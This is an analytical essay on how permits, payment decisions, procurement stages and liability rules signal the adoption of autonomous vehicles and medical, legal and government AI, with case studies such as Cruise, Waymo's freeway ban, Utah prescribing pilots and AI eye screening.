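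Waymo's fleet was about 3,000 vehicles in May, according to ifeng's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026). Tesla's permit limit in one county is higher than that, though Waymo was the largest US operator and was running its cars in 11 cities. Ranking the companies by permitted vehicles would put Tesla five times ahead of Waymo in Nevada before either had carried a passenger under the new permits.

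The permit conditions in the Nevada orders are a better signal. The Authority issues each company's permit only after its staff verify matters such as insurance and vehicle inspections, and the company must then start operating within 120 days. A forecaster will therefore learn fairly quickly whether an approval leads to deployment. The number of vehicles that pass inspection would be more informative than the ceiling, if the Authority publishes it.

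### Tesla's permits and its announcements

Forecasters can learn from the permits a company has not sought, as Tesla's record in California shows. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (February 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been saying for more than a year that a driverless service in the state was months away, subject to approval. State records showed that Tesla had done nothing in 2025 to get that approval. According to CBT News, it had logged no autonomous test miles for six years running, and only 562 since 2016.

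Tesla carried passengers in California with a person in the driver's seat. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026) reported that Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said the company held the same permit as a limousine firm and was not operating an autonomous vehicle service. A count of robotaxi rides that included Tesla's Californian rides would therefore have included rides with human drivers.

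The permit process also sets a minimum wait. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, got its first paid driverless permit from the Commission 209 days after applying, and Waymo waited 241 days. In February 2026, Tesla could not yet apply because it first needed the DMV's deployment permit. A forecaster could therefore have given a very low probability to paid driverless Tesla rides in California by August, without judging how well the cars drive.

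Test mileage is an even earlier signal under California's new rules. Since April 2026, makers of light vehicles have had to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish each stage in 50 days. Tesla could easily afford this, so a year without test miles suggests that it has no near-term plan for the state.

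Tesla's lack of a Californian permit is strong evidence about its plans in California but weak evidence about its plans in the United States as a whole. The company runs a service in Houston that it calls Robotaxi and has Nevada's approval, and it may prefer states that require fewer steps.

### Cruise's suspension and the freeway bar

On 10 August 2023 the Commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and Cruise to expand its existing paid service there. TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE* describes how Cruise's service began in 2022, with 30 cars running at night at up to 30 miles per hour. Two years after the approvals, Waymo was providing a million trips a month and Cruise no longer ran a taxi service. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the permits alone, because the same body approved both on the same day.

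Other evidence might have helped predict the end of Cruise's robotaxi service. Within days of the approval, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash paused before the dragging. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the service.

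A forecaster in September 2023 already had a reason to lower the probability for Cruise, because its fleet had been halved. But few would have guessed that the decisive event would be the company's conduct towards its regulator, which driving tests don't measure.

By mid-2026 the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers, Cruise and Pony.ai, according to the State Assembly's paper. Until April 2026 its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it was reluctant to do either. The new rules let it limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or type of road, so forecasters should probably expect more reversals than this record suggests, most of them partial.

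On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 5 November three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can cope with construction zones and emergency scenes.

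Earlier in 2026, after videos showed its cars in construction zones, Waymo had voluntarily suspended freeway rides for six weeks. When the same kind of failure happened again after the company had changed its software, it was reasonable to expect the regulator to step in.

The public learned of the ban on 17 November, six days after it took effect, so a test of this signal should use the later date. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). One state's decision can therefore reduce use in others, and a forecaster who treats states as independent will understate the chance of a national setback.

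Rides on city streets continued. A question about "Waymo's permit in California" would be hard to settle after 11 November, because the company still had a permit but had lost some of the permissions it gave. A question about the number of rides would avoid this ambiguity.

### Rides and crashes in late 2026

In mid-November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company had been aiming for a million a week by the end of the year, which would have required roughly doubling its rides in six weeks. It was still expanding before the freeway bar. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October the company announced new territory in five markets, including San Diego as far north as La Jolla.

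Fortune also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In August the company had cited 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, over 220 million miles. The two percentages measure different kinds of crash, so comparing them doesn't show whether safety changed. Both come from Waymo, but insurers' data offer a separate check.

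Raw crash counts can't show whether robotaxis are safer than people unless we also know the miles driven and who was at fault. Companies across the industry reported 927 crashes to the federal road safety agency in the twelve months before June 2026. Since 2021 they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which the Assembly's paper classes 183 as minor and seven as serious.

The DMV barred Waymo from freeways despite its low crash rate, acting on a repeated failure in one situation. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. Repeated errors of one type may predict restrictions better than the average crash rate does, but two cases, Cruise and Waymo, are too few to establish this.

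### Prescribing in Utah

US states decide who may prescribe medicines, and they generally allow only doctors and certain other licensed professionals to do so. Utah has an office that can temporarily relax such rules for individual companies. In January 2026 the state announced that software from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A second pilot, in which software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, began on 5 October (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

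A new prescription is a larger step than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient. Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which limits the harm it can do. Supervision loosens with the number of patients:

| Patients | What the physician does | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | Assistive |
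| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Autonomous |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Autonomous |

The AI launched in October was assistive. Patients could get a prescription without seeing a doctor, as headlines reported, but a doctor still approved each one. A forecaster tracking autonomous prescribing should not count it as having begun before patient 101.

Another reason movement between the stages is more informative than the launch is that it requires patients, while an agreement with the state can exist without any. If the hundredth patient arrives after five weeks, the pilot is handling about 20 a week and will need another 20 weeks to reach 500. If it takes a year to reach 100, demand is weak and the legal permission matters little.

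Progress also provides some evidence of safety, though less than it may seem. If a doctor finds no serious error among n patients, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Software that made one serious error per thousand patients would have a 61% chance of making none in all 500. The pilot can therefore expose a bad system, but rare harms would probably appear only later, when doctors are checking samples.

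Who decides each step also matters. If state officials must approve a move to weekly samples, the move shows that they looked at the results and were satisfied. If the count alone triggers it, the move shows only that patients came and nobody stopped the pilot.

Adoption by other states would be a stronger signal than a third pilot in Utah, because Utah's officials have already shown that they are willing to allow pilots. Some states have the legal means. A Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need. Such a law is a weak signal until a regulator uses it for prescribing. Even a successful pilot with 500 patients would be far from wide use, because US pharmacies fill billions of prescriptions a year.

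### Licences for legal services

Law has two barriers that a forecaster should keep apart. Rules against unauthorised practice limit who may give legal advice or represent someone, and in the United States they generally require a licensed lawyer. Separate rules in most states forbid people who aren't lawyers to own a share of a law firm. A technology company that wants to sell legal services may run into both. (People who simply put a legal question to a chatbot avoid the issue in practice.)

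The first barrier has stopped at least one well-publicised launch. DoNotPay planned to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but its chief executive dropped the plan after warnings from state bar officials, NPR reported in January 2023. As with Tesla in California, a forecaster could have discounted the announcement by checking which permission the company had.

Utah and Arizona have loosened their rules in different ways. Since 2020 Utah's Supreme Court has run a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved companies can operate under waivers of either rule. Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership in 2021 and licenses the resulting firms as "alternative business structures". Researchers at Stanford Law School report that by 2025 Arizona had 136 of these firms, up from 19 in 2022, while the number of companies in Utah's sandbox had fallen from 39 to 11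 after the court narrowed who could take part.

Arizona's licence changes who may own a law firm, but lawyers must still take responsibility for the legal work, so the Arizona figure is mostly not a leading indicator of AI lawyers. Money from outside owners could pay for more automation, but it could equally pay for advertising. Utah's sandbox is more relevant because it can admit services that software provides. It also collects data from participants on the services they deliver and the complaints they receive. Its decline shows that a trial scheme can shrink while AI is improving quickly.

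In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, the first firm to offer legal services through AI. Garfield drafts the letters and court documents that businesses need to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

The authorisation is a full licence for a firm, and named solicitors remain accountable for what the software produces. The software may not propose case law, where invented citations are a known risk, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. That makes it assistive AI under the definition used here, although it is unusual for the reviewer to be the client, who may know no law. A forecaster could reasonably count such a system as autonomous, because no professional has to check each document, but should decide whether to do so before looking at the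 numbers.

English law firms don't have to publish how many matters they handle, so Garfield's authorisation can't be compared with actual use in the way that Waymo's permits can. The courts of England and Wales receive over a million money claims a year, so 1% of them would be more than 10,000 cases. A company's count of registered users or letters sent would not show whether it was near that level. Garfield's authorisation shows that this regulator will accept such a firm if solicitors answer for it. A second and third authorisation would show whether other firms want to work on those terms.

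### How much a permit raises the probability

A permit that the law requires differs from most signals in one respect. Every lawful success must have it, so its hit rate is 1 by definition, and a high hit rate is no sign of predictive power. All the information is in the false-alarm rate F:

LR(permit) = 1 / F

According to the Assembly's paper, the number of robotaxi companies with a California permit to test with a driver peaked at 58, and six have received a permit to test without one. Three have received a driverless deployment permit. Only Waymo has reached a million passenger trips a month in the state. If that is the outcome being predicted, and the 58 are treated as the full set, the rough success rate is one in 58.

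| DMV permit | Companies | Share that reached a million trips a month | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 58 | 2% | 57 / 57 = 1 | 1 |
| Testing without a driver | 6 | 17% | 5 / 57 = 0.09 | 11 |
| Driverless deployment | 3 | 33% | 2 / 57 = 0.04 | 28 |

The permit to test with a driver doesn't help predict which companies in this group will succeed, because they all have it. The deployment permit did come before large-scale use, and few companies got it without succeeding, but a company with one still has only about a one in three chance of success. Waymo's later permits for new areas followed years of driving and a working business, so they mostly reflected that the company was ready, though in San Diego the Commission's review also determined the launch date.

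One success is far too few to trust these ratios. The set of 58 also makes the later permits look more predictive than they are, because many members never meant to run taxis. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, a list from March 2025, includes the chipmakers Nvidia and Qualcomm and the parts supplier Valeo. If only 20 of the 58 had wanted a taxi service, including all six with driverless testing permits, the deployment permit's false-alarm rate would rise to 2 out of 19, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 28 to about 10. The share of deployment permit holders that succeeded would still be one in three. Others, such as Zoox, may also succeed later, which would make the permits look better than they do now.

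## Payment and purchasing: medical devices and government buyers

Once a product has its permit, someone still has to pay for it. In US medicine, payment decisions appear in public codes, fees and yearly rules, so a forecaster can usually date them precisely. These decisions have a mixed record as signals of adoption. Breast-screening software spread to most of the country after Medicare began paying for it, but use of the AI eye test hardly grew after Medicare began covering it.

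### From authorisation to a price

| Step | Who decides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | FDA | Whether anyone will pay |
| Billing code | American Medical Association | Whether insurers will accept claims under the code |
| Coverage | Medicare, nationally or through regional contractors; each private insurer for itself | How much they will pay |
| Price | Medicare by yearly rule; private insurers mostly by negotiation | Whether the price exceeds the clinic's costs |

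Authorisation, a permanent billing code and a national Medicare price can come years apart. The FDA authorised the first AI eye test in April 2018, and the permanent code for such tests took effect in January 2021, but Medicare had no national price for them until 2022. During 2021, the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims set their own prices.

The delay arose because Medicare normally builds a fee from the staff time, equipment and supplies a service uses, and that method did not account well for software that reads the images itself. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, eventually used the value of a different eye service instead. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening* describes how CMS rejected the values an American Medical Association committee had recommended, while contractors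 set lower rates. The American Academy of Ophthalmology objected.

For care in a doctor's office, Medicare calculates the fee as

fee = relative value × conversion factor

The relative value reflects the resources a service needs, and the conversion factor turns it into dollars. Blake (2026) reported in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that the factor will fall for most doctors from about $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027, a cut of 2.3%. If the eye test's relative value stays the same, a fee of $40.28 will drop by 93 cents, and a clinic will need about a dozen more tests to recover the price of a $20,000 camera, which is little reason to change a forecast.

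Many AI products never reach the pricing stage. Changaris and Niameh (2026) point out in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* that outputs such as risk alerts generally match no existing billing code. Even with a temporary code, each insurer can still refuse the claim.

Medicare's data don't show greater use of AI services with permanent codes. In Manatt's analysis, the eye test was the only AI service with a permanent code in 2023. The heart-scan analysis, which had temporary codes and locally set prices, reached nearly 100,000 Medicare patients between 2018 and 2023. Software that looks for weak heart function in an electrocardiogram reached almost 40,000, even though it had only had a temporary code since January 2023.

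Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably accounts for much of the electrocardiogram figure. In 2023, nearly 13,000 of every million Medicare patients in Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic is based, received some AI-enabled care, compared with 136 per million in Vermont. A forecaster who extended the national trend from that year could have been extrapolating from one research project.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

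Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides what they mean. It is assistive AI of an early kind. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, but three years later radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. By 2008 they were using it on 74% of those in Medicare, and by 2016 some 92% of mammography facilities had it. (The last figure counts facilities, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.)

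Accounts date Medicare's payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography to 2000, 2001 or 2002. Congress passed a law in December 2000 that provided extra money for mammograms analysed with the software, and Medicare started paying it in April 2001. In January 2002, screening mammography moved onto the physician fee schedule, where CAD had its own code and price.

A test of payment as a signal should measure lead time from December 2000, when a forecaster could first have known that Medicare would pay. Starting in 2002 would make the lead time look a year shorter. It would also make the figure of under 5% look like a measurement from before payment began, although Medicare was already paying for part of 2001.

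Researchers with the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US mammography registries, later checked whether CAD helped radiologists find cancer. They compared 495,818 digital screening mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. They used tumour registries to identify which of the 323,973 women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of the mammogram.

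| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the totals show no benefit but don't prove harm. However, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had about half the odds of catching a cancer when they used it (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.29 to 0.97). This was not a randomised trial, and the two groups of women differed (83% of those screened with CAD were white, against 49% of the others), although the researchers adjusted for ethnicity, age and several other factors. They estimated that the US was spending over $400 million a year on CAD.

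The product therefore came into wide use after payment for it began, even though it did not improve accuracy in ordinary practice. This is good evidence that a payer's decision can matter more than performance, but there are two complications.

A forecaster in 2001 could not have seen these results. Studies of CAD contradicted one another then and for years afterwards, and some radiologists may have bought it because they expected it to work. The case shows that poor accuracy didn't stop adoption, but not that buyers ignored accuracy.

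Mammography was also moving from film to digital machines in the same years. Centres that used film had to scan each image before the software could analyse it, and digital machines removed that step. In the consortium's wider data, digital mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% of all screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the fee. But Britain's screening programme, which has two people read each mammogram and had no such fee, made little use of CAD.

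Separate payment for CAD ended when new billing codes included it in the price of the mammogram. The codes appeared in 2017, and Medicare switched fully to them in 2018, the year most accounts give. Separate claims had been the best way to count CAD use, so without them it was hard to tell whether use fell after separate payment ended.

### Autonomous tests for diabetic eye disease

*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.2% of nearly five million patients with diabetes had *any* of the eye imaging it tracked, most of it read by people. The share tested by AI was 0.09%, as noted earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (Jukić, Pavan and colleagues, 2025) misreports this result, stating that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between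 2019 and 2023. A forecaster who started from 5% would be about fifty times too high.

Even the 4.2% understates how many patients had their eyes checked, because eye specialists often examine a patient with diabetes without taking separate images, as Hutton notes.

A more useful comparison is with remote reading by people, in which a clinic takes the photograph and a specialist elsewhere looks at it. While the AI rate went from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients and human remote reading grew by 185.4%, all remote imaging together grew by 90.2%. If h is the human rate in 2021, and the total covers only these two methods, then

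(58.6 + 2.854h) / (58 + h) = 1.902

which gives h ≈ 54. The two methods therefore started out almost level. Two years later human reading had reached about 155 per 100,000, and AI was still at 59.

Medicare introduced a national price in 2022, midway through this period, but it had no visible effect on the AI rate. CAD use, by contrast, multiplied in the years after payment began.

AI testing was also concentrated in the South, where more than 80% of the patients who had it lived. The region accounted for 40% of other eye imaging. Almost half of the patients tested with AI were Black, compared with about a quarter of those imaged by other methods. This pattern would fit a few large health systems adopting the test early and few others following, although regional shares alone can't confirm that. If that is what happened, adoption by one more large system could noticeably raise the national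 rate, and a smooth trend line would be the wrong model.

Newer reports add little new data. In December 2025, Eyes On Eyecare still relied on the same 2021 to 2023 figures. A forecaster in late 2026 should check Medicare's yearly counts for the code before assuming use is still flat.

### Price, volume, equipment and workflow

A low price is the most common explanation for the poor uptake, but price alone can't explain why remote human reading overtook the AI test, since human reading pays clinics less. Manatt gives the national payment for the AI test as $45.75, while Eyes On Eyecare reports $40.28. AEYE Health puts the average national payment in 2025 at about $45 to $55 for AI and $17 to $18 for remote human reading. AEYE Health sells a competing AI eye test and has an interest in making AI look profitable, but even $40.28 would be more than twice its figure for human reading.

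Price can still matter together with the number of patients. A rough payback time for the equipment is

payback in years = F / (n × (p − c))

where F is the cost of the camera, n the number of tests a year, p the payment per test and c the cost of software and staff per test. Suppose a family doctor has 2,000 patients. About 10.5% of Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, which would be 210 of them. Perhaps a third of those miss their yearly eye exam, leaving 70 to test. With a $20,000 camera and an assumed cost of $25 per test, the payback times are:

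| Practice | Tests a year | Payback at $40.28 | Payback if the fee doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 70 | 18.7 years | 5.1 years |
| Ten doctors sharing a camera | 700 | 1.9 years | 0.5 years |

The single doctor won't buy the camera at the current fee, and might not at twice the fee. The group practice might buy it at either. Doubling the fee cuts the payback time by almost three quarters, because the cost per test stays the same and all the extra money goes towards the camera. A modest change in price can therefore matter a great deal when the margin is thin. (Clinics may also earn bonuses from health plans for completed eye exams, which would shorten the payback.)

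This helps explain why CAD spread and the eye test didn't. A mammography centre already had the patients, the images and a radiologist to read them, so it could collect the CAD fee thousands of times a year with little extra work. A family doctor has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit a new task into the visit, all for a few dozen patients.

Low volume and the cost of a camera can't be the only reasons, because remote human reading also needs a camera in the clinic. The AI test's clearance may not cover the camera a clinic already owns. The authorised programs also detect only diabetic eye disease, as Retinal Physician pointed out, while a specialist looking at the same photograph may notice something else. A health system with its own eye specialists can add remote reading without approving, connecting and maintaining new software.

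AEYE Health says its software gives a result in about a minute, while remote readers take days to weeks and return about 30% of images as unreadable. If those figures are even roughly right, clinics chose remote reading although it was slower and paid less. Equipment, integration and the test's narrow scope are therefore more plausible reasons for that choice than speed or price, though billing data can't distinguish between them.

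Accuracy in routine use may also have contributed. Jukić and colleagues cite sensitivities of 51% to 86% for AI eye screening outside trials. They also cite a comparison of seven systems, only one of which matched human graders on both sensitivity and specificity. These results come from many products and settings, so they are weak evidence about the programs sold in the US, but a cautious medical director could have seen them as a reason to wait.

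The IDx-DR test seems to help when a health system does the organisational work. In clinics that used it in a Stanford programme, the share of patients with a yearly eye exam rose from 65.2% to 72.8%, HCPLive reported in 2023. The number of health systems with such programmes is probably a better signal for forecasters than another change in the fee.

### Medicare's recent decisions on AI software

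Medicare pays hospitals differently from doctors' offices. For outpatient hospital care, it sorts services into groups and pays the same rate for every service in a group. Medicare can either assign AI software to a group and pay for it separately, or treat it as part of the scan it analyses, in which case the hospital gets nothing extra for using it.

CMS has been moving slowly towards a general policy on paying for software. HFMA's *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary* (2025), from an association of hospital finance managers, lists only a request for comments on this. On 2 July 2026 CMS published a proposed rule for 2027 that covers about 3,500 hospitals. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* calls the rule's software section the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for programs that analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis,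 risk score or treatment recommendation.

The proposal would rename this category "Software as a Medical Service" and temporarily place such products in New Technology payment groups, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for Software as a Medical Service*. CMS uses these groups for services that are too new to have reliable cost data. It pays hospitals separately for products in these groups, but can later move a product to a lower-paying group or include it in the price of the scan. CMS has promised a fuller plan next year, so a company's payment in 2027 would be a poor guide to its payment in 2029.

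CMS issued the final outpatient rule in early November 2026. Muoio (2026) reported in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that the agency had moderated its most contested proposals but kept them largely intact. A forecaster should take the terms for software from the final rule rather than July's summaries of the proposed rule, since CMS can change or drop any part of a proposal.

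Medicare mostly pays hospitals a fixed sum for each inpatient stay, so new software normally comes out of the hospital's own budget. A temporary add-on payment can cover part of the cost. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, CMS approved up to $137.53 per case for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, a program that flags abnormal CT scans, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. That is 65% of the average cost, which implies an average of about $212. A hospital paying that average would still have to cover at least $74 per case.

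Such add-ons usually last no more than three years. Rising use of the software while Medicare pays the add-on would be weak evidence of lasting demand, because hospitals may stop using it when the payments end. A forecast that extends beyond the add-on period should give separate probabilities for use during and after it.

CMS has also become less willing to grant add-on payments automatically. Under an "alternative pathway", products that the FDA had designated as breakthrough devices could qualify without showing that they substantially improved care. In the 2027 inpatient rulemaking, CMS objected to how little evaluation these applications received and moved to repeal the pathway. The first AI eye test and many later AI products have had breakthrough designations. If the pathway closes, the designation will be a weaker sign that payment will follow.

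Most of this money supports assistive AI. BriefCase-Triage, for instance, alerts a radiologist who still reads the scan. Payment for such software could increase the use of AI in hospitals without hastening autonomous use, and might delay autonomous use by making the assistive version profitable.

Payment for results could favour autonomous AI more than a fee per scan does, because the company keeps what it saves by having software do the work. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, describes a separate Medicare approach that gives companies recurring payments for managing chronic disease and reduces them if patients miss defined targets. This approach also removes the need for a billing code for each AI task, so Medicare claims would be a worse guide to how much AI is in use.

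### Government tenders, contracts and use

A public buyer usually goes through several stages before its staff use a system. In a tender, it describes what it wants and invites bids, but it can cancel without buying. A framework agreement sets prices and terms with approved suppliers, usually without obliging anyone to order. A contract commits a particular buyer to pay. Use begins only when staff handle real cases with the system, and they may rarely do so even under a contract for 10,000 licences.

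In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its main list of approved suppliers. OpenAI then offered each agency ChatGPT for $1 for a year. News reports often describe steps like these as a government "adopting" AI, but a $1 order shows little more than curiosity. Renewal at a normal price would be much better evidence that staff were using the product.

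US agencies also need to know that a cloud product is secure. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews such products so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. A FedRAMP authorisation removes an obstacle, but every agency must still approve the product for its own systems. FedRAMP's public marketplace lists the agencies that have approved each product. Growth in that list is a better signal than the original authorisation, although it doesn't show how many cases the product handles.

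Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with more than 1,700 entries for 2024. Each entry gives a stage, such as development or operation. The share of entries in operation in one year does not show how many projects reach use, because agencies add new projects and drop old ones. Each inventory therefore mixes recent ideas with projects kept from earlier years.

A forecaster should instead follow the same entries over time. Suppose a hypothetical inventory lists 100 pilot projects. A year later, 30 are in operation, 45 are still pilots, 10 have ended and 15 are missing from the list. The share that reached operation within the year is 30% if all the missing projects failed and 45% if they all went into operation under new names. Reporting that range is more honest than leaving out the 15 missing projects and reporting 35%.

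The inventories also leave out intelligence agencies and most military uses. Like the business surveys, they count a minor tool the same as a system that helps decide thousands of benefit claims. To identify autonomous AI, a forecaster would have to read the descriptions and find out whether an official reviews each decision.

England's National Health Service provides a clearer measure of the gap between buying AI and using it. In 2023 it launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest scans and X-rays to 66 hospital trusts. University College London researchers who studied the programme found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients. The causes included busy staff and old, incompatible IT systems.

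All 66 trusts had funding and a place in a national programme, so these are favourable conditions. If a similar programme started now, a reasonable starting estimate would be that about two thirds of hospitals would have some clinical use 18 months after the planned contract date. The estimate should be lower for hospitals that must find their own money, and much lower for the share of hospitals using the technology on most eligible scans.

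Singapore, acting as a single national buyer, has deployed the eye-screening program SELENA+ across the country, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The software sorts the photographs first, and people then assess those it flags. If nobody checks the photographs it clears, the system is autonomous for those patients and assistive for the rest, so forecasters should count the two groups separately. Economic modelling put the saving at about 20% of screening costs.

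A retrospective evaluation covering 11 years in Scotland found that software could reduce manual grading to about 44% of screening episodes while catching 96.6% of observable disease. A national programme can keep the saving in labour because it employs or pays the graders. In the US, which has no central screening programme, a family doctor who buys the software pays for the camera, while much of the benefit goes to insurers and patients.

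The signals worth watching depend on who buys the test. In a country with a central programme, one tender can cover most patients, and the main uncertainties are whether the programme will buy and how long installation will take. In the US, thousands of practices decide separately, so a forecaster needs to know how many have enough patients for the test to be profitable.

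## Court rulings and liability laws

A hospital that could profit from an AI system still has to consider who pays when the system harms someone. Liability depends on rules that mostly predate AI, and courts have only begun to apply them to it. Legal events are public and have known dates, as permits and fees do, but they usually concern harm from years earlier, often involving software the maker has since replaced.

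### Who may have to pay

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. For a doctor or lawyer, reasonable care usually means what a competent colleague would have done. This standard discourages early adoption, because a doctor who relies on unusual software and misses a disease has departed from normal practice. If most doctors come to use the software, the same standard starts to discourage refusing it.

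An organisation can also be negligent, for example by buying software without testing it, and it usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. When no employee reviews an AI system's output, a claimant has to argue that the organisation chose or supervised the system badly, or that the output counts as the organisation's own act.

Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. Many legal systems have long left it unclear whether software on its own counts as a product. FDA clearance usually gives a maker little protection. The US Supreme Court held in 1996 that clearance based on equivalence to an older device does not generally block injury claims under state law, and nearly all the devices on the FDA's AI list were cleared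 on that basis.

Agency law covers one party acting for another. The party that delegates a task is normally liable for how its agent does it, but sometimes the agent is liable too.

| Rule | Who pays | Likely effect on autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The doctor, lawyer or other professional | Favours review of every case until AI becomes normal practice |
| Organisational negligence | The hospital or firm | Favours testing and monitoring, and deters use where savings are small |
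| Product liability | The maker | Makes buyers more willing and makers more cautious |
| Agency | The customer, and possibly the supplier | Gives suppliers a reason to leave final decisions to customers |

Contracts can also change who pays for harm. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that most medical AI suppliers disclaim liability, which leaves doctors as "liability sinks" who are held responsible for decisions they barely control. But a contract between a hospital and a supplier doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue either of them.

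### Why uncertainty can delay use more than a higher cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital can install a system for $1 million and save $500,000 a year for five years. If it knows that claims will cost $250,000 a year, it expects to net $1.25 million over the five years, so it installs the system and ends up $250,000 ahead.

Now suppose a pending court case will decide within a year who pays for errors. The hospital thinks it is equally likely to owe nothing or $450,000 a year. The average is $225,000 a year, which is less than the known cost.

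| | Install now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Known cost of $250,000 a year | +$0.25 million | $0 |
| Even chance of nothing or $450,000 a year | +$0.375 million | +$0.5 million |

Under uncertainty, installing now brings in $1.5 million if the case goes well and loses $0.75 million if it goes badly, for an average gain of $0.375 million. If the hospital waits, it loses a year of savings but can decide not to install after a bad ruling, so its average gain is half of 4 × 0.5 − 1, or $0.5 million. The hospital therefore waits, even though its expected liability has fallen.

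This hospital considers only average outcomes, and one that also dislikes uncertainty, as in the formula of Tomei and colleagues, has a further reason to wait. Legal uncertainty causes little delay if installation is cheap, because a buyer that rents software by the month can start now and stop after a bad ruling. It should therefore delay the adoption of robotic surgery more than a subscription to a chatbot.

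*Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a panel held by the research organisation RAND. Participants warned that court rulings could differ from state to state, leaving developers and deployers unsure of their legal position. They suggested safe harbours, which protect companies that follow agreed standards. These were panellists' opinions, and the panel did not measure whether such uncertainty had delayed any developers or deployers.

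### Which legal events deserve most weight

The table lists events from least to most informative. The order is based on what each event decides, because there are too few AI cases to calculate hit rates.

| Event | What it settles | What a forecaster can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint filed | Nothing | Someone alleges harm; filing in a US federal court costs $405 |
| Motion to dismiss denied | The claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true | Similar lawsuits become more likely |
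| Settlement | This dispute only | The price of one case, if the terms are public |
| Verdict | The facts and the sum, subject to appeal | What other juries might award |
| Appeal decision | The law for lower courts in that region | Who will probably pay in later cases |
| Statute in force | A general rule with a start date | Who pays, often before anyone is harmed |

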